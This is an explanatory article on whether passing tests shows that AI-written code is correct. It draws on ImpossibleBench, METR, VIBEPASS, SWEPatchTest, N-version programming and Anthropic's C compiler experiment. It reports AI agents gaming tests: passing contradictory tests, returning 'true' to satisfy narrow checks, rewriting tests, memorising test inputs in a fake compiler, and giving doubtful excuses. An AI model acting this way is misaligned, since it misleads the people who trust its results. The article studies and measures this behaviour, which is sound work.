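GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting tasks, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Pass rates were much lower on the contest puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Each puzzle fits in one file and the agents had no tools for them, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tasks and how much from the setup.

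Some of these passes may be legitimate. In one conflicting task, from Astropy, an error message names the property that tried to use a missing attribute, and the issue asks for it to name the missing attribute instead. The altered tests check for both names, so a message that mentioned both would pass and would arguably still do what the issue asks.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) later used ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, but excluded 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones as broken. Even if GPT-5 had passed all of those legitimately, it would still have passed about 72% of the remaining one-off tasks and 43% of the remaining conflicting ones. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), which used another set of altered SWE-bench tasks, found that 51 of its 349 altered tests concerned behaviour that the issue never specified, so a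 model that followed those tests would not be contradicting the issue.

### Telling models to stop

Zhong and colleagues also varied the wording of the instructions for the conflicting puzzles. The loosest instructions were to implement the specification and pass all tests. The strictest were to examine the tests critically and, if one was flawed, to stop and say why. GPT-5's pass rate fell from as high as 92% under loose wording to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable puzzles.

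On SWE-bench the wording mattered less. GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks was 54% with strict instructions and 66% with looser ones. Letting agents submit a phrase that ended the run and called for a human helped more. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks, where an agent can learn from a failed test. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on the original tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones.

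GPT-5 probably understood the puzzles equally well under each wording. The wordings differed in how much weight they gave the tests. Even the loosest wording can't be followed in full, because no program can implement the specification and also pass every test. Zhong and colleagues also found that models were more likely to pass the altered version of a task if its original version was easy, which we would not expect if the passes came from confusion.

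*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, an experiment with four models on an impossible sorting task, also found that agents often acknowledged in writing that they were taking a dishonest approach. In other cases, the model's intent is less clear. One Django task asks for code that stops relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test expects the outdated name to take precedence. Opus 4.1 followed the test and explained this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task.

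So a pass on ImpossibleBench is good evidence that the code departs from the instructions, but weak evidence that the model misunderstood them.

### Models from 2026

Newer models can still behave this way. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 81% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks in Biyani and Dvijotham's study. Assuming it passed all 51 tasks with unspecified behaviour, removing them lowers the figure to about 78%. In June 2026, METR reported that this model broke the rules of its software tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives the result as 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the rule-breaking passes are treated. METR considered neither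 figure reliable.

Other models and setups gave very different results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents puzzles from ImpossibleBench, with a rule against gaming the tests and an instruction to report any task they could not complete as specified. GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, broke the rule 7% of the time. When Vaid added one sentence stating that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests, single agents broke the rule in 30 of 68 runs. Agents in teams that had neither this sentence nor earlier work to look at broke it in 4 of 68. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule. Even after seeing a teammate's rule-breaking code marked as accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

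The sentence about acceptance defines what will count as success, not what the program should do. Claude seems to have taken a similar instruction just as literally during one of the large ports of 2026, when it was told to make the code compile and left some functions as empty stubs. Training can also affect how often a model games the tests. After Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on coding tasks that rewarded gaming the checks, its pass rate on the altered puzzles rose from 3% to 38%.

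Biyani and Dvijotham tried to catch the contradiction before any agent starts work. In their system, a model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Another copy of the model translates the tests into Lean, which then checks whether any program could satisfy both. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved a conflict in 51% of the altered tasks, wrongly cleared 8% and gave no verdict on 35%. A model that judged the tasks just by reading them wrongly cleared 40%, although it raised false alarms on only 2.3% of unaltered tasks, compared with 6.0% for the system. The system also found conflicts in 9 of 22 real cases from GitHub, and proved 8 of them.

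Anyone can recheck such a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. But the proof is about the two translations, so somebody still has to judge whether they match the original request and tests. Biyani and Dvijotham judged 52 of the 60 they read to be faithful. *SWE-Proof* reports a related weakness in that models tend to write incomplete specifications.

### VIBEPASS: finding the fault as well as writing the code

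If passing tests reveals so little about understanding, understanding could be tested another way. A programmer who understands what a program is for should be able to say whether a given version is wrong, find an input on which it fails, and fix it. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Salesforce, tested 12 models on these three tasks and compared the results with their scores for writing programs.

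The benchmark has 173 faulty model-written programs for 76 LiveCodeBench problems. Each program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests. To expose a fault, a model must supply a valid input and its correct output. The attempt counts only if the faulty program gets that input wrong and an accepted human-written program gives the stated output. The table shows results for half of the models, in percent. The repair column is for models that knew the code was faulty but received no test.

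| Model | Writes a correct program | Recognises faulty code | Exposes the fault when told there is one | Recognises and exposes it unprompted | Repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 80 | 69 | 48 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 75 | 63 | 59 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 | 83 | 80 | 75 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71 | 84 | 68 | 65 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 79 | 71 | 70 | 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 46 | 57 | 39 | 13 | 20 |
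| Mean of all models tested | 63 | 71 | 61 | 50 | 59 |

The scores for recognising faulty code appear to cover only faulty programs, so a model that called every program faulty would get full marks. The scores that also require an input that exposes the fault are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct programs for 92% of the problems but recognised and exposed only 48% of the faults. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote fewer correct programs but recognised and exposed many more faults.

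Models rarely had trouble with the format. On average, 86% of their inputs were valid, but only 64% made the faulty program give a wrong answer. Models usually failed by choosing an input that the faulty program handles correctly, such as 2024 for the leap-year function. When a model found an input that exposed the fault, it nearly always gave the right output too.

The 11 models that did both tasks averaged 59% on repairing programs and 60% on writing them from scratch. Asking a model to write its own test first lowered the repair rate to 52%. When that test exposed the fault, the model repaired about as many programs as with no test. Tests that missed the fault seem to have misled the model.

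Models that write better programs are generally also better at finding faults, so Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of reasoning does not scale with general coding ability seems too strong. Across the 12 models in their results, the scores for writing programs and for exposing known faults have a correlation of about 0.8, or 0.64 without the weakest model. There are still exceptions large enough to make a model's writing score a poor guide to its fault score. The comparison is also rough, because the writing scores average over 76 problems and the fault scores over 173 programs. The absolute scores are probably out of date, because Bansal and colleagues chose problems that at least two of three older models had failed, and tested only models from March 2026 or earlier.

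### Does passing code show understanding?

The case for saying that it does not can be set out in four steps:

1. The code passes its tests.
2. Many different programs would pass the same tests.
3. Understanding what the program is for is what would make the right one likely, on inputs that nobody tested.
4. A pass alone does not show which process produced the code, understanding or something else that fits the tests.

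How strongly a passing result supports the claim that code is correct depends on the tests. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so passing them is a reason to think the code is wrong.

Many programs would pass the tests. A function that answers yes or no for each of 400 years can do so in 2⁴⁰⁰ ways. Tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 fix three of the answers and leave 2³⁹⁷ possible functions, a number with 120 digits. This count exaggerates the practical risk, because nobody would write most of these functions. The risk comes from wrong programs that someone might plausibly write, such as `year % 4 == 0`.

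*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) gives a larger example. Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were asked to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour in a demo application that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests but not read them. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222, but in 7 of the 11, some of the behaviour existed only in the demo, and the library's version was missing or unused. Two of the programs scored 222. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column-resizing code, one still passed all 29 resizing tests and the other failed 12. Only the one that failed had the library the agents had been asked to build.

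The step about understanding is the weakest. Understanding makes correct behaviour on untested inputs more likely, but so do other things. A model that remembers the reference patch will get the untested inputs right as often as the patch does. A model that calls a well-tested date library doesn't need to understand the Gregorian calendar. A preference for simple code can also lead to the right program without much understanding, although for leap years the simplest rule that fits the tests is wrong. And people who fully understand a task still make mistakes. So understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct behaviour, and the step holds only as a claim about probability.

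The same goes for the last step. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that the author understood the task as follows:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if understood) / P(pass if not understood)

If an agent can see the tests and edit its code until they succeed, it is almost certain to pass whether or not it understands the task, so a pass is little evidence of understanding. If it has only one attempt at difficult tests it has never seen, it is much less likely to pass without understanding, so a pass is stronger evidence. A pass alone therefore doesn't show what produced the code, but it can be evidence of understanding.

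### Replies to the argument

Whether code is correct seems to depend on the code, not on who wrote it. A calendar function that is right for all 400 years in the cycle is right no matter who wrote it. Where someone can check every case, or prove the code against a specification they accept, the author's understanding no longer matters for that version of the program. But most checks are incomplete. People who accept code after a partial check rely on some belief about how it will behave in the cases they didn't check, and for human colleagues that belief often rests on what the author seems to understand.

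A stronger reply is that success on many varied, unseen tests is evidence of understanding, and that we have little other evidence of it in people either. Suppose that code written with understanding passes each unseen test 99% of the time, and code written without it 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing 20 in a row is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, with understanding and 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, without. Passing all 20 therefore multiplies the odds of understanding by about 70. But if all 20 tests exercise the same feature and so pass or fail together, they give no more evidence than one test, and the odds rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.8, or about 1.2. The variety of the tests therefore matters far more than their number. *SpecBench*, a 2026 benchmark, applies this idea by letting agents see tests of single features and then grading them on hidden tests that combine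 those features.

Unseen tests have their own limits. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used them to look for code fitted to the visible tests, and found that they added little to the judgment of a model that read the code. Unseen tests also don't check requirements that no test covers. In the six runs where Ma and colleagues' agents had no access to the tests, every run delivered a real but unfinished library. These programs scored between 148 and 189 out of 222, lower than the programs whose libraries did nothing.

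Human programmers misunderstand things too, and the students whom Smith and colleagues studied overfitted to their tests as badly as the repair tools did. The argument applies equally to human code, so it gives no reason to hold models to a standard that nobody meets. But it is a reason to be careful about trusting models in the same ways we trust people. If people who write good code are usually also good at spotting faults in it, a reviewer can reasonably infer one skill from the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on VIBEPASS suggest that this inference is riskier for models.

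On balance, passing the tests that an agent used while writing its code is weak evidence that it understood the task, though good hidden tests can provide strong evidence. Neither point is a reason to think that language models cannot understand specifications.

### Programs that nobody can explain

Even a correct program will need to change, and then it matters whether anyone knows why it was written the way it was. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main aim of programming is for the programmers to build a theory of how running the program solves the problem, rather than to produce programs. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has such a theory can do the thing in question and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

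Naur's main example was a compiler. The group that wrote it gave the code and full documentation to a second group, which wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group's designs often ignored facilities that were already in the compiler and documented at length, and instead added patches that spoiled its structure. The original programmers saw the problem at once and could suggest simple alternatives. Naur concluded that they knew something the documentation had not conveyed.

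On this view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. Naur pointed out that a dead program may go on running and giving useful results. Its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By that definition, a large generated program that passes its tests but that nobody has understood is dead from the day it is released. A test suite won't reveal this, because it checks only what the program does now. If the shop wants to change its discount, the tests can show that $100 orders still qualify, but not whether anybody intended that.

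Naur may have separated programmers from the program text too sharply. The blogger codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, was disappointed that Naur places the theory entirely in programmers' minds and doesn't say that a program's own structure bears it out. Names, structure and comments preserve some of the reasons behind a program, and a model can read all of them in minutes. Naur thought that rebuilding a theory from the text was so difficult that a new team should usually discard the old program and start again. That advice is easier to follow than it was in 1985 because rewriting now takes less effort, and the models in VIBEPASS did about as well starting from scratch as repairing somebody else's code. But VIBEPASS uses contest puzzles, which come with a complete statement of what the program must do, whereas for most working software part of that statement exists only in the memory of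 the people who built it.

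## SWEPatchTest: tests written by the models themselves

When nobody has written down what a program must do, the fullest description a model can find is often the code itself. A model that writes tests for that code may take the expected answers from it, faults included. Zilberfeld (2026), in *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken*, gives an example with payment cards, which stay valid until the end of the month printed on them. Here is a shortened version in Python:

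```python
def is_expired(month, year, today):
    return date(year, month, 1) < today

def test_card_in_its_last_month():
    assert is_expired(9, 2026, date(2026, 9, 16)) is True
```

The function compares today's date with the first day of the month, so a card marked 09/26 expires on 2 September instead of at the end of the month. The test uses 16 September, when the card should still work, so the right answer is `False`. The model wrote `True`, which is what the faulty function returns, so the test can't reveal the fault. It will fail only when somebody corrects the function, and they will then have to work out whether the test or the correction is wrong.

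Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and put small faults into the changed code, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed. They then gave a model the faulty change and had it write tests. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the original, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the original. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

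In practice, test generators would probably discard even those few useful tests. They usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and a test that has found a fault fails. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. They also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to each project, and 83% to 91% still enforced the fault at the end. However, the faults were artificial, and the simulated developer accepted every test without reading it.

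### Three requirements for a test suite

A generated test suite can also be poor without copying anything. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' tests distinguish good patches from bad ones. Their October 2026 benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, with 342 from SWE-bench Pro, 167 from SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 from DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks. They collected 82,579 patches by coding agents for these tasks and ran the official tests on each. The 27,749 patches that passed form the correct pools, and the 54,830 that failed form the incorrect pools. An average task has about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches.

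An agent writes a test suite for the issue, and the suite has to meet three requirements:

- reproduce the fault, by failing on the unfixed code and passing with the reference patch
- accept every correct patch
- reject every incorrect patch

The table shows results for eight models, in percent. The second and third columns are averages over patches, and the others are shares of tasks.

| Model | Reproduces the fault | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | Accepts all correct | Rejects all incorrect | Meets all three |
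|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 50 | 89 | 29 | 48 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65 | 62 | 84 | 30 | 35 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68 | 67 | 86 | 31 | 32 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33 | 41 | 80 | 23 | 49 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 50 | 62 | 85 | 30 | 32 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | 49 | 83 | 28 | 36 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 45 | 81 | 23 | 41 | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 39 | 54 | 85 | 25 | 38 | 3.7 |

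GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but its test suites met all three requirements on only 57 of the 619 tasks. Its lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance.

Meeting one requirement does little to help a suite meet the others. A suite that failed every patch would reject all the incorrect ones but also all the correct ones, and a suite that checked nothing would accept them all. A good suite has to be strict about what the issue requires and lenient about everything else. Reproducing the fault involves only two versions of the program, so it is weak evidence of whether the suite will judge the other 130 or so correctly. If success on the three requirements were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would meet all of them on about 8% of tasks (0.59 × 0.29 × 0.48). The actual figure is only slightly higher.

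Perfection over a whole pool of patches is a harsh standard. A suite with a 99% chance of catching each of 89 incorrect patches, independently, would catch them all only 41% of the time. For a decision about a single patch, the average rates matter more. With GPT-5.6 Sol's suites, a correct patch passes about 50% of the time and an incorrect one about 11%, so by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by about 4.4. A failure is much weaker evidence, because about half of the correct patches fail too, and an agent that trusted the suite would discard them. If a patch is equally likely to be correct or incorrect before testing, the chance that it is correct is about 81% after a pass and 36% after a failure.

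A patch counts as correct here if it passed the official tests, but those tests may check behaviour that the issue doesn't specify. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a global setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite reproduced the fault. It didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error for an empty list, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty list. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests were visibly weak or too strict, but some of the remaining disagreements probably also concern behaviour that the issue doesn't specify.

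The tasks are also harder than average. Of the 849 that passed the quality checks, a second filter removed the 230 whose fault a panel of models could consistently reproduce. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had met all three requirements on all 230, its rate would be only 34%. On the tasks from DeepSWE, its rate was 2.7%, because its test suites rejected 97% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 34% of the correct ones.

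Lu and colleagues took the patches from many models, so their results describe the quality of the tests in general. They don't isolate the extra risk when one model writes both the patch and the tests.

### When the tester repeats the coder's mistake

Suppose that a coder and a tester each misread 10% of the requirements. If their misreadings are independent, both misread the same requirement 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the tester repeats 80% of the coder's misreadings, the figure is 8% (0.1 × 0.8). For 1,000 requirements with one test each, that gives:

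| | Independent tester | Tester who repeats 80% of the coder's misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Code wrong, test fails | 90 | 20 |
| Code right, test fails | 90 | 20 |
| Code wrong, test passes | 10 | 80 |
| Code right, test passes | 810 | 880 |

The table assumes that two people who misread the same requirement misread it in the same way. If they don't, the test may still fail, and fewer faults get through. The tester who shares the coder's errors lets through eight times as many faults but produces only 40 failing tests to investigate, compared with 180 for the other tester, so the worse arrangement looks smoother to the team. Asking the same tester for more tests won't help much if they all rest on the same misreading.

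How many mistakes two agents share depends partly on what the tester sees. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent can pick up the first one's misreading from its code, explanations or tests. Two copies of one model may also make the same mistake without any contact, because they have the same training.

People who work separately share errors too. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed having several teams write the same critical program and using the output that most versions produced. Others proposed comparing two versions, as with Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, and accepting any output on which they agreed. Both ideas assume that separate teams rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two American universities. Each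 student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a trusted version.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

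About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and one way is to check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of the two values. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged through earlier use. They also warned that the result came from one fairly small program and did not show that multiple versions are useless.

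In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models in five agent systems, using the original specification and asking for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. The program needed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. A tester that made the same mistake in its expected answers would not have caught it.

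Voting still reduced failures, from a mean of 387 per million inputs for single programs to 131 for a majority vote across all possible groups of three programs. A second opinion therefore helps, but less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

### Tests written first and tests kept hidden

One remedy is to write the tests from the specification before the code exists. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions that models had written for programming exercises, and had five models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty solution. All five models showed this gap, which ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1 mini.

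The expected answers seem to be the main problem. Tests written with the code in view often used inputs that triggered the fault but gave the wrong expected answer, as in the card example. Once a model had the code, adding the task description improved detection by only about two points. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to check them, but still found fewer faults than with the description alone.

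Writing the tests first takes little effort and seems clearly worthwhile, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. That is partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect and used mostly small models. A model can also misread the specification both when it writes the code and when it writes the tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, which then ran on a correct human program and on wrong programs for the same request. The correct program passed only 30% to 56% of each model's suites. It passed 56% of Claude Fable 5's suites, but those suites failed only 13% of the wrong programs, so the wrong programs passed more often than the correct one. The 13% figure comes from only seven projects, and its 95% interval runs from 1% to 29%. The model had already produced a wrong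 program in each of those projects, so their specifications may have been unusually easy to misread.

Another remedy is to hide some tests from the coding agent. In *SpecBench*, whose 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their results varied widely on hidden tests that combined the same features. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Hidden tests are good at exposing code that fits only the visible tests, but they can't expose a misreading shared by the person or model that wrote them.

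### A different model, or deliberate mistakes

Using a different model as the tester should reduce shared errors, but the evidence suggests that it does so only partly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 contest problems and simulated majority votes among five solutions. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures when the solutions came from more than one model, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, where an independent check would be most useful.

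A model's ability to write tests may matter more than whether it also wrote the code being tested. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that keep running after an upgrade of Python, Node.js or SQLite but return different results. A check on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input that the researchers wrote from the release notes cut this to 6.5%, and three inputs from the model GPT-5.6 Luna cut it to 7.0%. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could compare every pairing of repairing and testing models, tests from the most capable model worked best, and models tested their own repairs no worse than they tested another model's.

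But the models in that comparison supplied only the inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software, so a model's misreading could not affect them. When GPT-5.6 Luna also had to decide which inputs the old output was still right for, a check using only those inputs accepted 15.7% of the wrong repairs. Choosing inputs seems to be easier than judging which outputs are still right.

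An earlier analysis behind *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) seemed to show that a tester from a different company had a very large advantage. Almost all of that advantage came from an output limit that cut off one model's longer replies.

That study used mutation testing. One model writes a suite, and another receives a list of the mistakes deliberately added to the code that the suite missed, then writes tests to catch them. No model has to judge the result, because a test either fails on the altered code or doesn't. Mutation testing worked well when Yu and colleagues strengthened SWE-bench's tests, but they started from reference patches that projects had accepted. If the starting code is wrong, the method can reward a bad test. For example, a mutant of the card function that adds one to the month keeps the card valid until the start of October, which is almost right.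 The generated test fails on this mutant, and the tool counts that as a success. Coverage has a similar weakness. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage was a moderately good guide to bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but a poor one when they wrote them from buggy code.

### Scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM, which makes access-management and security software, relies on such checks more than most companies do. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by its co-founder and chief technology officer, describes a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the most consequential question in software development right now may be how to prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests.

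In the team's first attempts, agents passed narrow tests by returning `true` every time, and they could rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore turned to scenarios, descriptions of a user's task from beginning to end, which it often keeps outside the codebase. A model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. To run scenarios in bulk, the team built "digital twins", programs that imitate Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google services. McCarthy says the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour this way.

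That figure measures speed. McCarthy defines satisfaction but reports no score for it, no fault rate, and no comparison with human-reviewed code. He also publishes no data for his claims that the twins reproduce the real services' edge cases and that agents now accumulate correctness rather than errors over long tasks. His account is good evidence that a company can work this way, but not that the resulting software is reliable.

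Keeping scenarios away from the code is still a sensible response to agents that rewrite or memorise tests, and *SpecBench* supports it. This separation is less effective against misreadings that models share. If a model judges the scenarios and agents built the twins, the judge and the twins may both repeat the coding agent's mistakes. Much then depends on the people, who design the specifications, curate the scenarios and watch the scores, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026). The commentary expresses unease that a maker of security software treats human review as an obstacle. User stories are a weak check on security because a user can complete every task even when an intruder can also get in.

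Interpreting a satisfaction score also requires knowing how the judge errs. In the example with 1,000 requirements, the code is right on 90% of them. An independent judge with the same error rate as the coder would approve 82%, while a judge that repeats 80% of the coder's misreadings would approve 96%. A team could have people grade a random sample of the runs, without seeing the judge's verdicts, to find out which kind of judge it has.

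## Claude's C compiler: random programs against a 99% pass rate

A compiler is easier to check than most software. Whether StrongDM's product would satisfy a user is partly a matter of opinion, but C has a published standard, large collections of test programs, and mature compilers that anybody can run on the same input. The best known of these compilers are GCC, which most Linux developers use, and Clang, part of the LLVM project. In February 2026, Anthropic described an attempt to have AI agents write a C compiler from scratch, with tests instead of human supervision.

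Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks. Each agent claimed a task, edited its own copy of the code, merged the result into the shared version and started again in a new session. Nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The agents had no internet access. Their compiler can build a bootable Linux for three families of processor, as well as the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It also passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite.

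According to the only human-written paragraph in the project's README, *CCC*, a person wrote test cases for Claude to pass but never debugged the code with it interactively.

### Why the tests had to be nearly perfect

Carlini set the goal and a few features of the design, then left the agents to decide what to work on. They mostly picked the next obvious problem, usually a failing test. Carlini therefore argues that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. If a compiler gets unsigned division wrong but still passes the tests, the agents will have no reason to look at unsigned division.

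Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the feedback they gave. Carlini collected existing test suites, wrote scripts to build and check open-source programs, and added tests for mistakes that the agents kept making. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from merging such changes. Agents would also spend hours running tests if nobody stopped them, so a fast mode ran only 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, which helped it detect whether its latest edit had broken anything. Different agents got different samples, so together they still covered the whole suite.

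### Finding a faulty file with GCC

Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to get it to compile a different open-source program. Dividing the work this way failed when they reached the kernel, the core of Linux, because its source files all end up in one program that either works or doesn't. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes.

Carlini's solution was to use GCC as an oracle. A C compiler translates each source file separately and a linker joins the results, so one kernel can contain some files from GCC and some from the new compiler. The search works like this:

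1. A script picks a random set of files for the new compiler and compiles the rest, which is most of the kernel, with GCC.
2. If that kernel works, the problem isn't in the chosen files, and the script can try others.
3. If the kernel fails, the cause must be among the new compiler's files, so the script recompiles some of them with GCC and tests again.
4. If the kernel still fails, the faulty file is among those that the new compiler still handles. If it now works, the faulty file is among those that moved to GCC. Repeating this eventually leaves one file.

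If each build compiles half of the remaining suspect files with GCC, ten builds are enough to find one bad file among 1,024. Because the sets of files were random, different agents had different bugs to fix and could work in parallel again.

The search works only if a single file causes each failure. Even after the new compiler could handle every file on its own, some pairs of files still failed together. Suppose a function in one file passes a small number to a function in another, using a register with room for a larger one. The new compiler's code for the first file leaves stray bits in the unused part of the register, and its code for the second file reads the whole register. If GCC's code clears those bits when passing a number and ignores them when receiving one, the kernel fails only when the new compiler compiles both files.

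Halving can miss such a pair because, if the two files fall into different halves, each half works when GCC compiles the other. Carlini used delta debugging, which can handle this case. It compiles one half with the new compiler throughout while narrowing down the other half to a single file, then keeps that file on the new compiler and narrows down the first half in the same way. With 1,024 suspect files, that takes about nine builds for each half.

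This is a coarse form of differential testing. The files compiled by GCC are almost certainly good, but the test checks only whether the finished kernel works. If the new compiler mistranslated a driver for hardware the test machine doesn't have, the kernel would probably still work and nobody would notice.

### What the tests did not ask for

Carlini lists several limits of the compiler. It calls GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on an x86 PC, because its own version came to more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's. It fails to build some projects. Even with every optimisation on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the fixes often broke something else.

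Other tests found gaps that a suite of valid programs would be unlikely to reveal. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), written by someone who has worked on several industrial compilers, tried this one on examples from a book on the C standard. The compiler handled rare features such as complex numbers, but it accepted many programs that the standard requires a compiler to reject, including some that do arithmetic on whole records or declare the same name twice in the same scope. Shape of Code suggests that the model rarely saw such errors because it learned from source code that compiles. The tests may have contributed just as much, because building Linux or Doom doesn't check whether a compiler rejects invalid code. A successful build with this compiler therefore doesn't show that a program's types match.

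The same review found code for an optimisation that calculates a repeated expression once and reuses the result, but the machine code for a few small programs still repeated the calculation. A test that checks only a program's output can't detect this, since the output is correct either way.

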